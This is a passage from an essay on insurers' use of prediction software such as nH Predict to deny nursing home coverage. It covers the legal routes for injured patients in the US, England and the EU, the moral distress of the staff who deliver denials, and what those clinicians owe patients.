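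UnitedHealth did better on pre-emption. Under the Medicare Act, the federal standards for these plans supersede "any State law or regulation" except laws on licensing and solvency. Before a 2003 amendment, they displaced only state laws that conflicted with them. Tunheim concluded that a state claim now fails if it regulates the same subject as a federal standard, even if the two agree.

That disposed of five of the seven claims:

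- The families said UnitedHealth had unjustly enriched itself by keeping money it owed for care. To decide this, the court would have had to work out what UnitedHealth should have covered, which Medicare's rules determine.
- They said it had acted in bad faith. The court would have had to decide whether using nH Predict to deny coverage was reasonable, and federal rules already govern how plans make these decisions.
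- They relied on laws in Oregon, Minnesota and California that require insurers to evaluate claims reasonably. These cover the same ground. The Oregon claim was for negligence per se, in which breaking a statute counts as negligence.

The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's documents told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care. A court can check whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should have covered or how well nH Predict works. Tunheim later confirmed that the claims extend only to breaches of those documents, according to the March 2026 order on disclosure from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota.

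The largest lawsuit over automated denials therefore depends on a sentence in the insurer's paperwork. If UnitedHealthcare had promised nothing about who decides, this theory would have had no basis, and an insurer can presumably reword its documents for future members. The sentence is also ambiguous, because "clinical services staff" could include naviHealth's coordinators. UnitedHealth might argue that it kept its promise even if a coordinator effectively made the decision.

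Contract law is also poorly suited to compensating people for a broken hip or a death. It normally gives them the value of what they were promised, which is why the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance. Tunheim held that courts cannot use state law to decide whether it was reasonable to end someone's care this way, though that is the question most people would want a court to answer.

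What a patient can claim from an insurer thus depends heavily on how she is insured.

| Her cover | Can she sue the insurer over the injury? | What she can seek |
|---|---|---|
| Private employer plan | Not if her complaint is only that it refused benefits (Davila) | The benefits, or a court order to provide them |
| Medicare Advantage | Not under state laws on reasonable claims handling (Lokken) | Coverage through Medicare's appeals, and damages if the plan broke its own written promises |
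| Workers' compensation in California | No, not for a reviewer's refusal of treatment (King) | Workers' compensation benefits |
| A California policy outside these schemes | Yes (Wilson) | Damages, if the refusal was a substantial factor in the harm |

### Can a medical board discipline the signer?

A patient who cannot sue the medical director can still complain to the director's state licensing board. The board can intervene only if refusing coverage counts as a medical act.

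In December 1992 John Murphy, medical director of Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona, refused to approve gallbladder surgery that two doctors had recommended. The surgeon operated anyway. Laboratory tests showed that the patient had needed the operation, and Blue Cross paid. The surgeon then complained to the state board. Murphy responded that he was "not involved in the practice of medicine".

An Arizona appeal court held in *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (Ryan, 1997) that Murphy had substituted his own medical judgment for that of the patient's doctors, so the board could review what he did. Insurers had warned that the board would face a flood of complaints from disgruntled doctors and patients, but the court left that worry to the legislature. The board had voted only to send Murphy a letter of concern, which is public and may count against him in a later case but is not itself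 a punishment.

In *State Board of Registration for the Healing Arts v. Fallon* (2001), the Supreme Court of Missouri ordered Richard Fallon, a medical director at Prudential, to appear before the state board. He had ignored its subpoena after he denied an operation as unnecessary. The court held that ERISA did not excuse him, because the board was examining his medical judgment and not awarding anyone benefits. It also noted that the patient could not sue him for malpractice. A board can still investigate a medical director in that position, but it can't compensate the patient.

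The main authority on the other side is *Morris v. District of Columbia Board of Medicine* (Farrell, 1997). Gregory Morris, a medical director, oversaw a Blue Cross process for reviewing bills after treatment. Panels of doctors made the recommendations, and he passed them on in letters he signed "M.D." The board accused him of practising without a licence. Farrell found that he had not been practising medicine, since the uncontradicted evidence was that he "had no say in the outcome". Farrell added that the result could be different for a medical administrator who regularly questioned doctors' treatment decisions, because it depends on what the person does, not the job title.

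These rulings awkwardly imply that the less thought a doctor gives an automated denial, the stronger her argument that the board has no authority to review it. The Missouri court stressed that Fallon had used his training and had not simply looked up the procedure on a list. A Cigna doctor who approved 50 denials in 10 seconds could say that the decisions came entirely from a list and that she only relayed them, as Morris did.

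I doubt that the argument would usually succeed. A letter telling a patient that a test was "not medically necessary" reads as a medical opinion, and a doctor who signs it without forming one has arguably done something worse than make a poor judgment. Cigna's own defence would also weaken her argument, because the company told a federal court that its directors did make the decisions. But the gap is real enough for a state to close it by statute. *10.1.1 Ethical Obligations of Medical Directors* (2022), the American Medical Association's guidance on these jobs, reproduces a 1999 report which says that the Federation of State Medical Boards has recommended that states define the practice of medicine to include deciding whether proposed treatment is necessary. Even that definition might not cover decisions about bills for care that the patient has already had.

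### England: the clinician's mistake and the employer's money

English law has no equivalent of ERISA to restrict a patient's claims against the organisation that employs her doctor. If an NHS hospital discharges a patient too early and she falls, a court first asks whether a clinician was negligent. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have supported what he did and that opinion is logically defensible.

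If a nurse or junior doctor is negligent in the course of their work, their employer is vicariously liable, which means it has to pay for the mistake. The patient therefore normally sues the NHS trust that runs the hospital, and a state indemnity scheme covers the cost. The nurse or doctor is very unlikely to pay damages personally, but a professional regulator can still investigate them.

A patient can also argue that the trust itself was negligent, for example by buying an unsafe discharge tool or telling staff to follow it. This is harder to prove, because she needs to know how the tool performed on other patients. The trust pays in either case, but a claim based on the clinician's conduct is easier to bring, as expected from the "liability sink" argument.

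If a public body refuses to fund care, the usual challenge is judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful. A judge can cancel an unlawful decision and order the body to decide again, but rarely awards compensation for harm suffered in the meantime.

### The EU's new rules on defective software

Most of these cases do not name the software maker as a defendant. NaviHealth is a defendant in Lokken, but it also reviews claims for the insurer, and the surviving legal claims are about the insurer's promises, not the quality of the program. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive should make it easier to sue companies that only supply the software, because it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect in its product even if it was not careless.

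Under its provisions, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient because someone else, such as a doctor, also contributed to the harm.

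The directive applies more easily to a faulty insulin calculator than to a coverage forecast. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not a purely financial loss such as a nursing home bill. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a company could argue that it promises nothing about anyone's safety when it sells software that predicts the length of a stay. Our patient would also have to show that the average of 16.6 days led to her fall, even though an insurer chose to rely on it and a doctor discharged her.

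Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. A patient can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if her country misses the deadline, she will have to wait for its legislation. Software already on the market remains under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. The UK has left the EU, so the new rules will not help a patient in England.

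### Does the law concentrate liability on clinicians?

Treating doctors in the US bear some of the liability. They are the only people involved in a denial whom almost any injured patient can sue for the full cost of her injury, however she is insured. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that some would judge a doctor harshly for going against a machine's advice. Even if insurance covers it, a malpractice payment made on a doctor's behalf is recorded in a national database that hospitals check before hiring.

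Although clinical staff are the easiest people to sue, none of the rulings described here ordered a nurse, therapist or doctor to pay damages for delivering a denial or complying with one. Wickline's doctors were not defendants, and every witness said that they had met the standard of care. Wasserman lost a motion, Murphy received a letter, and Fallon had to attend an interview. All of those cases involved human reviewers, so they are only a guide to how a court would treat staff who followed software. Some clinicians may also have paid to settle claims without any court ruling on what they did.

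The staff member who delivers a denial faces the least legal risk. A court is unlikely to find a nurse negligent if she delivers a valid notice on time, answers questions honestly and reports what she sees. The person who signs the denial is formally responsible for the decision but is often protected from liability to the patient it harms.

The law leaves much of the harm with the patient. A doctor who protested the denial and took reasonable care isn't liable, and if federal law blocks the claim against the insurer, the patient has nobody left to sue for the injury. The insurer therefore risks little. If it wrongly refuses $6,000 of nursing care under an employer plan, it keeps the money unless the patient sues, and if she wins, it will usually owe the $6,000 and perhaps her legal fees.

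## What does delivering these decisions do to staff?

Delivering an insurer's denial can harm nurses, even though patients are unlikely to sue them for it. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, was a care coordinator at naviHealth. When she visited nursing homes, patients and managers knew that coverage was about to end, and she found it hard to look them in the eye. Some relatives screamed at her, and she got used to telling them she was just a messenger, according to Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters who investigated the company.

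### What is moral distress?

The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in a 1984 book on nursing ethics. He wrote that it arises when someone knows the right thing to do but institutional constraints make doing it "nearly impossible". By this definition, a nurse has moral distress only if she has judged what the right thing to do is and something outside her control stops her from doing it.

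Jameton deliberately left dilemmas, in which a person can't tell which course is right, out of his definition of moral distress. VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues (2025) explain in *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* that he thought the word "dilemma" softened nurses' complaints and diverted criticism from the institutions and colleagues who had stood in their way. In 1993 Jameton added that the distress has two stages, according to *Moral distress*, a study of nursing staff in dementia care. People first feel anger, frustration and anxiety at the obstacle. Later they feel a second kind of distress, which researchers also call moral residue, because they didn't act on the first.

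Many researchers now prefer a broader definition of moral distress. *What is 'moral distress' in nursing?*, a study of critical care nurses, found that nurses were also distressed when they felt uncertain or torn. VanderWeele and colleagues include any distress that arises because an experience threatens a person's beliefs about right and wrong, or their sense that they themselves, other people or institutions are good. The competing definitions have caused confusion. *What is 'moral distress'?*, a 2017 literature review by Morley, Ives and colleagues, concluded that much of the research lacked conceptual clarity.

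Suppose a nurse is upset by handing over a denial but isn't sure whether her patient needs another week in the nursing home. She has moral distress by the broad definition but not by Jameton's. According to *Causes of moral distress among midwives*, Jameton acknowledged in 2017 that some questions about the definition were open, including whether a practitioner has to know what is right or only have an opinion about it.

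Clinicians can be wrong about coverage, and sometimes about care. Judith Sullivan's medical team disagreed with her insurer, but she lost two appeals and a hearing. Any distress her team felt was real whichever side was right. Widespread moral distress among staff is a reason to examine an insurer's denials, but it isn't proof that they were mistaken.

### Burnout, moral injury and second victims

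Three other terms often appear alongside moral distress.

| Term | Meaning | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral distress | Distress at being unable to do what one thinks right (narrow), or at any experience that threatens one's moral beliefs (broad) | A therapist hands over a notice she thinks is wrong and goes home angry |
| Moral injury | Moral distress that persists | A year later she still feels ashamed and no longer trusts her employer |
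| Burnout | Exhaustion, detachment and a reduced sense of achievement, usually because the work demands more than the worker's resources allow | A doctor is worn out by insurance forms, including those for requests the insurer approves |
| Second victim | A clinician traumatised by an error or accident that harmed a patient | A coordinator learns that a patient whose case she mishandled has died |

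The idea of moral injury comes from work with soldiers. The doctor Albert Wu coined "second victim" in 2000 for clinicians who had made serious mistakes. That term seldom fits a nurse who correctly delivers someone else's decision, because she has made no mistake. She may not find out what happened to the patient. Former naviHealth staff told Ross and Herman that they didn't always know how patients fared after they left.

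Whether staff have burnout or moral distress affects what an employer might do to help. A hospital that thinks its doctors are burned out may offer shorter hours or a mindfulness course. Shorter hours would help an exhausted doctor, but they wouldn't get her patient's treatment approved. *Moral Injury in Medicine* (2026), a report by Physicians for National Health Program, which campaigns for a single public insurer, quotes a family doctor who said that "no amount of yoga" would make her patients' insurance problems less distressing.

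### How researchers measure moral distress

The standard questionnaire, the Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals (MMD-HP), lists 27 situations. They include feeling pressure to order unnecessary tests and following a family's insistence on aggressive treatment that the clinician believes is not in the patient's interest. The closest to an insurance denial is being unable to provide the best care because of "pressures from administrators or insurers to reduce costs".

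Respondents rate how often each situation happens and how much it distresses them, both from 0 to 4. Researchers multiply the two ratings, which gives up to 16 points per situation, and add the products for a total between 0 and 432.

A nurse who very frequently faces cost pressure (4) and finds it mildly distressing (1) scores 4 points for that item, as does a nurse who rarely faces it (1) but finds it extremely distressing (4). The total therefore can't distinguish frequent mild distress from rare extreme distress, and a single denial that troubles someone for years barely raises it.

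*Linguistic and psychometric validation of a German version* (Forster, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) tested the questionnaire on intensive care nurses at two university hospitals. The 147 who answered every item averaged 106.9 points, with scores from 3 to 325. That average is hard to interpret on its own because, according to *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons*, researchers have not agreed on what counts as a high score.

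None of the 27 situations involves software or announcing a decision that someone else made. A nurse who delivers denials every day could report some of her distress under the situations about cost pressure and some under those about abusive patients and relatives, and a researcher could not tell from her total that denials were the cause.

### From the notice to the distress

Suppose a physical therapist has spent two weeks treating the 84-year-old woman with the broken hip. She has watched her patient struggle to stand and believes the woman needs another week. The plan has ended coverage, and the therapist can't extend it. When the woman's daughter asks why, the therapist has only the form to go on. The daughter starts to cry or shout, and the therapist has to stay in the room until somebody signs.

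She believes the patient needs care that she cannot provide, which is enough for moral distress in Jameton's sense. Without reasons for the decision, she can neither defend it nor show the family where it went wrong. The daughter's reaction makes the denial harder to put out of mind, and if people dislike the bearer of bad news, as John and colleagues found, she may also lose some of the trust she has built up. The medical director who approved the denial from the patient's records never has to face the daughter.

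Staff may have to deliver repeated denials to the same patient. Gary Bent went to a Connecticut nursing home after brain surgery in 2022. When his wife, Gloria, mentioned that naviHealth had telephoned, the staff groaned and told her she had "just entered a battlefield", according to An Arm and Leg's *Son of Medicare* (2024), a podcast on health costs. They correctly predicted a series of denials. She won two appeals and lost the third. Her husband went home with a fever and was in hospital the next day with meningitis.

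NaviHealth declined to comment on Bent's care, and nobody has shown that the denial caused his illness. But the staff's prediction suggests they had seen this happen to other families. Another woman, Michelle Freed, told Ross and Herman that she came to expect a denial of her mother's care every Thursday. If moral residue builds up, a nurse may find the fourth notice to a family harder to deliver than the first, even if the patient has won every appeal.

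### Does it help to know the reason?

Not knowing why the insurer refused could make a nurse's distress better or worse, and none of the studies described here tested which.

Not knowing the reason for a denial could ease a nurse's distress by making her less certain that the decision is wrong. The insurer may have seen a test result that she hasn't, for example. By Jameton's definition, a nurse who thinks the insurer may be right has less to be distressed about. But the critical care nurses who felt torn are evidence against this, because they found uncertainty itself distressing.

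The effect on staff presumably depends a great deal on the reason for the denial. A therapist who agrees with the plan's facts may accept that coverage should end, and one who spots an error can correct it, which at least gives her something to do. But knowing the reason can also make things worse. NaviHealth's coordinators knew far more about the process than a nursing home nurse does, including that the company wanted stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction. That knowledge was a large part of what upset them.

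Staff aren't always distressed when they can't explain a decision. Nurses at Duke couldn't explain Sepsis Watch's scores, but many were proud of the work, which was meant to get patients treated sooner. Being unable to explain a decision is probably most distressing when the nurse already disagrees with it and can't change it.

An insurer could test this by attaching its detailed reasons to the notice in half the nursing homes it deals with. Researchers could then ask staff to rate their distress after each conversation on the moral distress thermometer, a single-question scale that Forster and colleagues used alongside the longer questionnaire.

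### What naviHealth's staff described

Ross and Herman wrote that naviHealth's focus on numbers plunged Lynch into a "moral crisis". The phrase is their summary of what she told them, and Herman used it again on the podcast to describe what several employees had said. Lynch herself said she realised, "I'm not an advocate, I'm just a moneymaker for this company."

One of Lynch's patients was a 78-year-old man who couldn't manage the stairs at home after knee surgery. When his predicted discharge date arrived, a manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. Lynch felt terrible asking, and the director of rehabilitation looked at her "like I had two heads". Lynch said that Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay, so ending his coverage may have been correct under those rules, even though it distressed her.

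Other staff felt they were taking part in something wrong. "I'm part of this gear that's turning, that's grinding out savings," said a former employee who had reviewed patients' charts. In 2021, coordinators in at least two states complained internally that naviHealth's doctors were ending coverage for seriously ill patients, including some who still needed antibiotics through a drip. When staff objected to one doctor who repeatedly overruled them, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was not aware of these complaints and that it trains its doctors to read all the documents.

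NaviHealth also wanted coordinators to ask patients why they had appealed. The company said this helped it resolve problems and was not meant to intimidate anyone. One former coordinator refused to ask, calling the question "almost like a threat".

Unlike a nurse at the nursing home, the company's coordinators had some influence over the decision. According to Ross and Herman, a coordinator could press for more days or recommend a denial, but one of the company's doctors made the final decision. She may still feel guilty about what she recommended, whereas the nurse is more likely to feel helpless. Jameton's definition of moral distress fits the nurse better, while the coordinator's guilt, if it lasts, is closer to moral injury.

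STAT interviewed five former employees for its July 2023 article and three for its November article, possibly with some overlap, while NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators. Unhappy staff are more likely to talk to reporters, and Lynch had lost her job for missing performance goals and paperwork deadlines. UnitedHealth says it does not give staff incentives to use the tool to deny care and judges their work on many factors.

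The interviews can't show how common this distress was, but they are good evidence that it happened. The accounts broadly agree with each other and with internal messages that employees wrote before reporters began asking questions. In the same interviews, several former employees said the software was useful for understanding what a patient needed, and one supported its use because most people would rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection.

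### What the surveys measured

Surveys reach far more people than reporters can. The American Medical Association's survey covers doctors' experience of prior authorization, and Physicians for a National Health Program asked doctors about moral distress. National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, surveyed its members about AI in early 2024. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) examined AI and moral distress together at a hospital in Romania.

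| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | 1,000 practising US doctors | Not reported | Represents doctors and campaigns to reduce prior authorization |
| Physicians for a National Health Program | 1,207 doctors in the main results, recruited through medical networks and colleagues | Unknown, because respondents passed the survey on | Campaigns to replace private insurance |
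| National Nurses United | More than 2,300 members | Not reported | Wants a pause on AI in health care and more nurses on each shift |
| Clej and colleagues | 239 of 271 nurses approached | 88.2% | No obvious stake in the result |

The American Medical Association found that 94% of doctors think prior authorization contributes to burnout, up from 89% a year earlier in its *2024 AMA prior authorization physician survey*. The newer survey took place online in December 2025, according to Word & Brown's *Doctors Skeptical of Insurers' Pledges to Rein in Prior Authorization*.

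The 94% figure measures whether doctors think prior authorization contributes to burnout, and it includes those who think it contributes only a little. It also doesn't separate the effect of denials from that of the paperwork. Doctors complete an average of 40 requests a week, which takes them and their staff 13 hours, and that would be tiring even if insurers approved every one. About a third of doctors (32%) say insurers often or always deny their requests. Six in ten are concerned that AI may increase denials, but that concern is about denial rates and is little evidence of how much distress denials cause them.

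A finding more relevant to powerlessness comes from the 2024 survey, in which 67% of doctors, asked why they don't appeal, said that past experience led them to expect to lose. Yet Medicare Advantage insurers overturned about four in five appealed denials that year. Even if doctors appeal only their strongest cases, some probably have more power to change a denial than they think.

Physicians for a National Health Program came closer to measuring moral distress, with a survey that used eight items adapted from the standard questionnaire and 14 new ones. In the survey, 44% of doctors reported being unable to provide necessary treatment because of insurance barriers. Another question found that 45% often or always felt unable to give the best possible care, and 68% had moderate or severe distress as a result. Moral distress had led 27% to leave a job.

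These percentages are probably too high for US doctors as a whole. The group recruited partly through its own mailing lists, and distressed doctors had more reason to answer and to forward the survey to colleagues who felt the same way. The report also calls the problem moral injury, but a single survey can't show whether doctors' distress persists.

In the nurses' union survey, half of the respondents said their employer used algorithms to judge how ill patients were, and 69% of those said the results didn't match their own assessments. Among nurses whose facilities scored patients' likely outcomes, risk of complications or progress towards discharge, 40% said they couldn't change a score to reflect their clinical judgment. Disagreement and lack of power are two conditions for moral distress, but the union published no figures on distress. The union also bargains over staffing, which depends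 partly on the software's ratings of how ill patients are.

Other surveys of nurses are more favourable to AI. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises health companies, surveyed more than 500 US nurses for *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* and reported strong belief in AI's potential. In *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 53% of nurses who used AI trusted it for patient care, compared with 12% of those who didn't use it. Using AI may build trust, or nurses who already trust it may be more willing to use it.

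Clej and colleagues' survey of nurses in Romania included an item on pressure to follow "a system-generated recommendation that conflicts with my clinical judgment". Nurses who were more tired of computer alerts were more inclined to override them, and moral distress accounted for part of that link. The link was weaker among nurses who felt safe to speak up in their teams. The researchers surveyed the nurses only once, so they can't tell whether distress made nurses distrust the software or the other way round. Another important limitation is that nurses can dismiss an alert but not a denial.

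### Is the problem denials or automation?

Financial limits on care cause clinicians distress even when no software is involved. In *Hard then, harder now*, 45 doctors training in internal medicine rated their distress at giving worse care because of cost pressure from administrators or insurers. Their ratings averaged 4.2 out of 16 before COVID-19 and 4.0 during it. The question did not specify how the decisions were made.

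NaviHealth's history helps roughly separate the two causes. The company used its algorithm for years before UnitedHealth Group bought the company. Former employees said they could depart from the algorithm's prediction until then, and that the trouble started when managers turned the prediction into a target. If they are right, similar software caused much less distress when staff could overrule it.

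The company also took on many more clinical staff, and one coordinator who usually had 27 patients had 40 in one week. Some of the distress may have come from the workload.

Staff also objected to naviHealth's written rules, which did not come from an algorithm. Until November 2023, the company's reviewers had to send most rehabilitation requests from permanent nursing home residents straight to a doctor. Two former employees said the doctors nearly always refused these requests, which naviHealth disputed. One called the practice "just wrong". When the company relaxed the rules, the same employee complained that it had "tied our hands so tight".

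Automation could still make the problem worse by increasing the number of denials, although nobody has measured this effect. Cigna's system made it worthwhile to refuse claims that would have cost too much to review individually. If an insurer did the same with nursing home stays, each nurse would have more of these conversations, even if they were no harder than before.

### When a refusal spares staff distress

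Clinicians also feel moral distress when patients get too much treatment. In Spain, *Measuring moral distress in health professionals using the MMD-HP-SPA scale* found that health workers' distress averaged 5.7 out of 16 for unnecessary or inappropriate orders and tests, and 5.1 for aggressive treatment at a family's insistence. Cost pressure from administrators or insurers averaged 5.0. Having more patients than they could safely look after scored much higher, at 9.8.

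An insurer that refuses a useless procedure may relieve the nurse who would have had to help with it. Software that approved sound requests immediately would also save doctors and their staff some of the 13 hours a week they spend on prior authorization.

Staff may also benefit from not making the decision. A therapist who ends a patient's stay herself has to live with that choice if the patient falls at home. If an insurer ends it, she can stay on the patient's side and help with an appeal. For some staff, it must be a relief to say truthfully that the decision wasn't theirs.

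### What ventilator committees were meant to do

Ethicists made a similar argument in March 2020, when hospitals feared the COVID-19 pandemic would leave them without enough ventilators. In the New England Journal of Medicine, Robert Truog, Christine Mitchell and George Daley warned that taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another could cause clinicians disabling distress. They proposed that a committee of respected clinicians should decide, so that bedside doctors and nurses could continue to act for their own patients.

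They also wanted the committee to tell the family. They worried that the treating staff, out of kindness, might say the ventilator would no longer have helped when the real reason was that another patient needed it. An insurer's denial also takes the decision away from the treating staff, but the nursing home's staff still have to deliver it.

Having someone else make the decision is most likely to protect bedside staff when they accept the criteria, can tell the decision-makers what they know about the patient, and don't have to announce a result they oppose. A doctor could then argue for her patient, lose, and still think the process was fair. It is more likely to harm staff when they think the decision is wrong, can't reach the person who made it, and have to face the family anyway. Staff can also accept a shortage of ventilators more easily than an insurer's wish to pay for fewer days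 of care.

Few hospitals rationed ventilators through these committees, so there is little direct evidence that they spare anyone distress. *Moral distress and ethical climate in intensive care medicine during COVID-19*, a Dutch study, allows an indirect comparison between those who make treatment decisions and those who mostly carry them out. The 41 intensive care doctors had an average distress score of 2.56 out of 16 and the 355 nurses 2.97, a difference that could be due to chance. The nurses did score significantly higher for poor care caused by organisational limits, at 5.01 against 3.34. The two jobs differ in many ways, but there is no sign in these figures that making a decision is more distressing than carrying out someone else's.

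*When Ethics Hurts*, a 2026 review of research on emergency nurses, also suggests that taking the decision away from staff may not relieve their distress. It describes nurses in overcrowded departments who had to put critically ill patients ahead of others. Their distress came from the continuing lack of resources, not from choosing whom to treat first. If a committee had made that choice, the nurses would still have had too little to offer the patients who were waiting.

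## What should a clinician say and do when handed such a decision?

A nurse who brings a family an insurer's denial can't give them more days of care, but she can choose what to tell them and whether to help them appeal. What she owes them depends partly on whether she has any responsibility for the denial.

On Monday afternoon, a nurse has to hand the 84-year-old woman with the broken hip a notice that her coverage ends on Wednesday. The nurse thinks that is too soon. One view is that the nurse has no responsibility for the denial because she didn't make it. Another is that she shares some responsibility because coverage can't validly end until somebody delivers the notice. A third possibility is that she has to answer for the denial even though she isn't to blame for it.

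### "I'm just the messenger"

Smith and colleagues hold that someone is responsible for the consequences of an action only if she could reasonably have foreseen them and was free to act otherwise. The nurse wasn't free to extend the coverage, so by this test she isn't responsible for ending it.

That seems right, but it only clears her of the insurer's decision. She was free to choose her own words. If she mumbles the deadline and the family misses it, she could have spoken clearly and could have foreseen that they might miss it.

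### Is delivering the notice a form of complicity?

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, analyse how people become involved in wrongs that others commit. An accomplice, in their sense, contributes to the wrong without being one of the people who plan it and carry it out together. An academic summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

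Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

- R is her responsibility for her own part. It depends on whether she acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing and knew that the act was wrong.
- B is how bad the main wrong is.
- C is the size of her contribution, including how essential it was, how close it came to the harm, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether she helped to plan it.
- S is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

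Suppose we score each from 0 to 1, with invented numbers. The nurse is under pressure and unsure whether the denial is wrong, so R is 0.3. B is 0.6, C is 0.2, and S is 0 because she wants her patient to stay. Her blame is 0.036. A medical director who signs the denial without reading the file and wants to save the insurer money might have an R of 0.9, a C of 0.8 and an S of 0.5. His blame is 0.88.

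The exact figures aren't meaningful, but multiplying them is. If R is zero, the blame is zero too, which is why a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but blameless. If the insurer was right to end coverage, B is zero and the nurse has no wrong to be complicit in, though she often can't tell whether the insurer was right.

Her contribution is also hard to judge. Somebody has to deliver the notice, but if she refuses, a colleague will probably do it within the hour, so her own part isn't essential. Delivering the notice helps the insurer end coverage, but it also helps the patient challenge the decision, because the notice includes instructions for appealing. A contribution counts for less if someone can reverse it, so a nurse who explains the appeal well is less complicit.

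Lepora and Goodin accept that contributing to a wrong can be the right thing to do when it is the only way to achieve some greater good, though they would still call the contribution a wrong. This may fairly describe a nurse who delivers a denial she opposes because no one else on the shift will explain the appeal properly.

### Answering for something that isn't your fault

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We would be disturbed if the driver felt no worse about it than a bystander. Enoch argues in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* that in some cases like this a person isn't responsible but has a duty to make himself responsible. In practice that means explaining, apologising or trying to put things right, rather than only pointing out, however truthfully, that it wasn't his doing.

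This explains why "I'm just the messenger" sounds inadequate from a nurse even though it is accurate, but not exactly what more she should do. In *Moral Entanglement*, Goetze (2021) distinguishes three meanings of taking responsibility: accepting fault, taking on new obligations, and fulfilling existing ones. Which one fits depends on how closely the event is tied to a person's actions and identity.

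The nurse shouldn't accept fault. It would be false, and she would be making herself the insurer's "moral crumple zone" by taking blame for a decision she didn't make. She hardly needs new obligations either, because as this patient's nurse she already has the ones that matter, which are to be honest, report what she has seen, and help the patient get care. She can say "I'm sorry this is happening," but she shouldn't say "I'm sorry we've done this to you" unless the nursing home did it.

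Expecting clinicians to take responsibility for such decisions could ask too much of them. Mason, in *Pitfalls of being in the world* (2023), notes that preconceptions about gender, race and class affect who tends to take responsibility. Most nurses are women, and a general duty to make amends for other people's decisions would fall heavily on the staff who already face the anger those decisions cause. Goetze also warns that demands to take responsibility can go too far, as when people expected all Muslims to answer for the attacks of 11 September 2001.

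The most defensible position is therefore a limited version of the third view. The nurse is accountable for how she delivers the denial and what she does next, but the insurer must still give the reasons for the denial.

### What would change the verdict?

If the nurse could override the denial, she would be making a decision each time she let one stand, and "I didn't decide" would be false. NaviHealth's coordinators are partly in this position, since they can approve more days but can't refuse them. A coordinator who believes a patient qualifies but sends the file to a medical director to protect her own figures deserves some blame if the director wrongly ends coverage.

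Now suppose the nurse has no such power but knows the denial rests on a mistake. The plan's file lists the patient as able to walk 50 metres, but she has read the therapist's note, which records 5. Handing over the form without mentioning the error would be a serious failure, because she may be the only person who knows both numbers, and passing on the right one takes a minute. A nurse who only suspects that coverage is ending too early has a weaker duty, which is to report what she has seen and let the reviewer judge.

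The personal consequences of refusing also matter, but they don't excuse everything a clinician does. A nurse with children to support who would lose her job for refusing to deliver denial notices has a good excuse for delivering them. She doesn't have the same excuse for hiding the appeal deadline, because telling the family about it is part of her job and normally does her no harm. Her excuse would be stronger if her employer punished staff for encouraging appeals, and the employer would then bear most of the blame for her silence.

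Finally, refusing to deliver the denial may not help the patient. If a colleague will deliver the same form ten minutes later with less explanation, refusing only spares the nurse's feelings. Refusing does some good if the nurse has been told to do something that is harmful in itself and that nobody needs to do, such as persuading the patient not to appeal.

### What the professional codes require

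The clearest duty is honesty. The American Medical Association's *Opinions on Financing & Delivery of Health Care* (2019) states that health plans may have the main responsibility for telling members about limits on coverage, but that doctors share it. Doctors should tell patients about treatments the plan may not cover, and about financial and other factors that could affect their care. For a doctor in a nursing home, those factors arguably include the home's interest in keeping the patient.

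The American Nurses Association's *Code of Ethics for Nurses* (2025) treats a demand to deceive patients or withhold information from them as a threat to a nurse's integrity. It also tells nurses to step in whenever a patient's rights or interests are in jeopardy. They should raise the problem with a manager first and then, if nobody corrects it, with outside bodies such as regulators, even at substantial risk to themselves. This procedure works better for dealing with a dangerous colleague than with an insurer's denial, because the nurse's manager usually can't correct the denial.

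A doctor's advocacy can include starting the appeal. According to the Washington State Medical Association's *Ethical issues*, a doctor must challenge a denial when a generally fair guideline produces an unfair result for a particular patient and the refused care would materially benefit her.

The guidance on AI is less helpful, because it is mostly about clinicians who use AI to make their own decisions. The UK doctors' regulator, the General Medical Council, advises in *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* that doctors are responsible for "the decisions they take" with AI. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* takes the same approach. Neither covers doctors who have to deliver the output of someone else's software.

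| Guidance | What clinicians should do | Whose decision it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association, on transparency | Tell patients about limits on coverage and alternatives outside the plan | The plan's, as well as the doctor's |
| American Nurses Association | Speak up for patients, and stay accountable for their own practice even when technology fails | Mainly the nurse's, though it recognises pressure to discharge patients to unsafe places |
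| General Medical Council | Answer for decisions they take using AI, and raise concerns if a system may harm patients | The doctor's |

The nursing code's line about technology concerns systems that assist nurses in their own practice. An insurer's forecast doesn't do that, so a manager would be misusing the line by telling a nurse that she is accountable for a bad forecast. Under the code, an institution may also share responsibility. The General Medical Council similarly expects developers and employers who create, test or update a system to remain responsible for that work.

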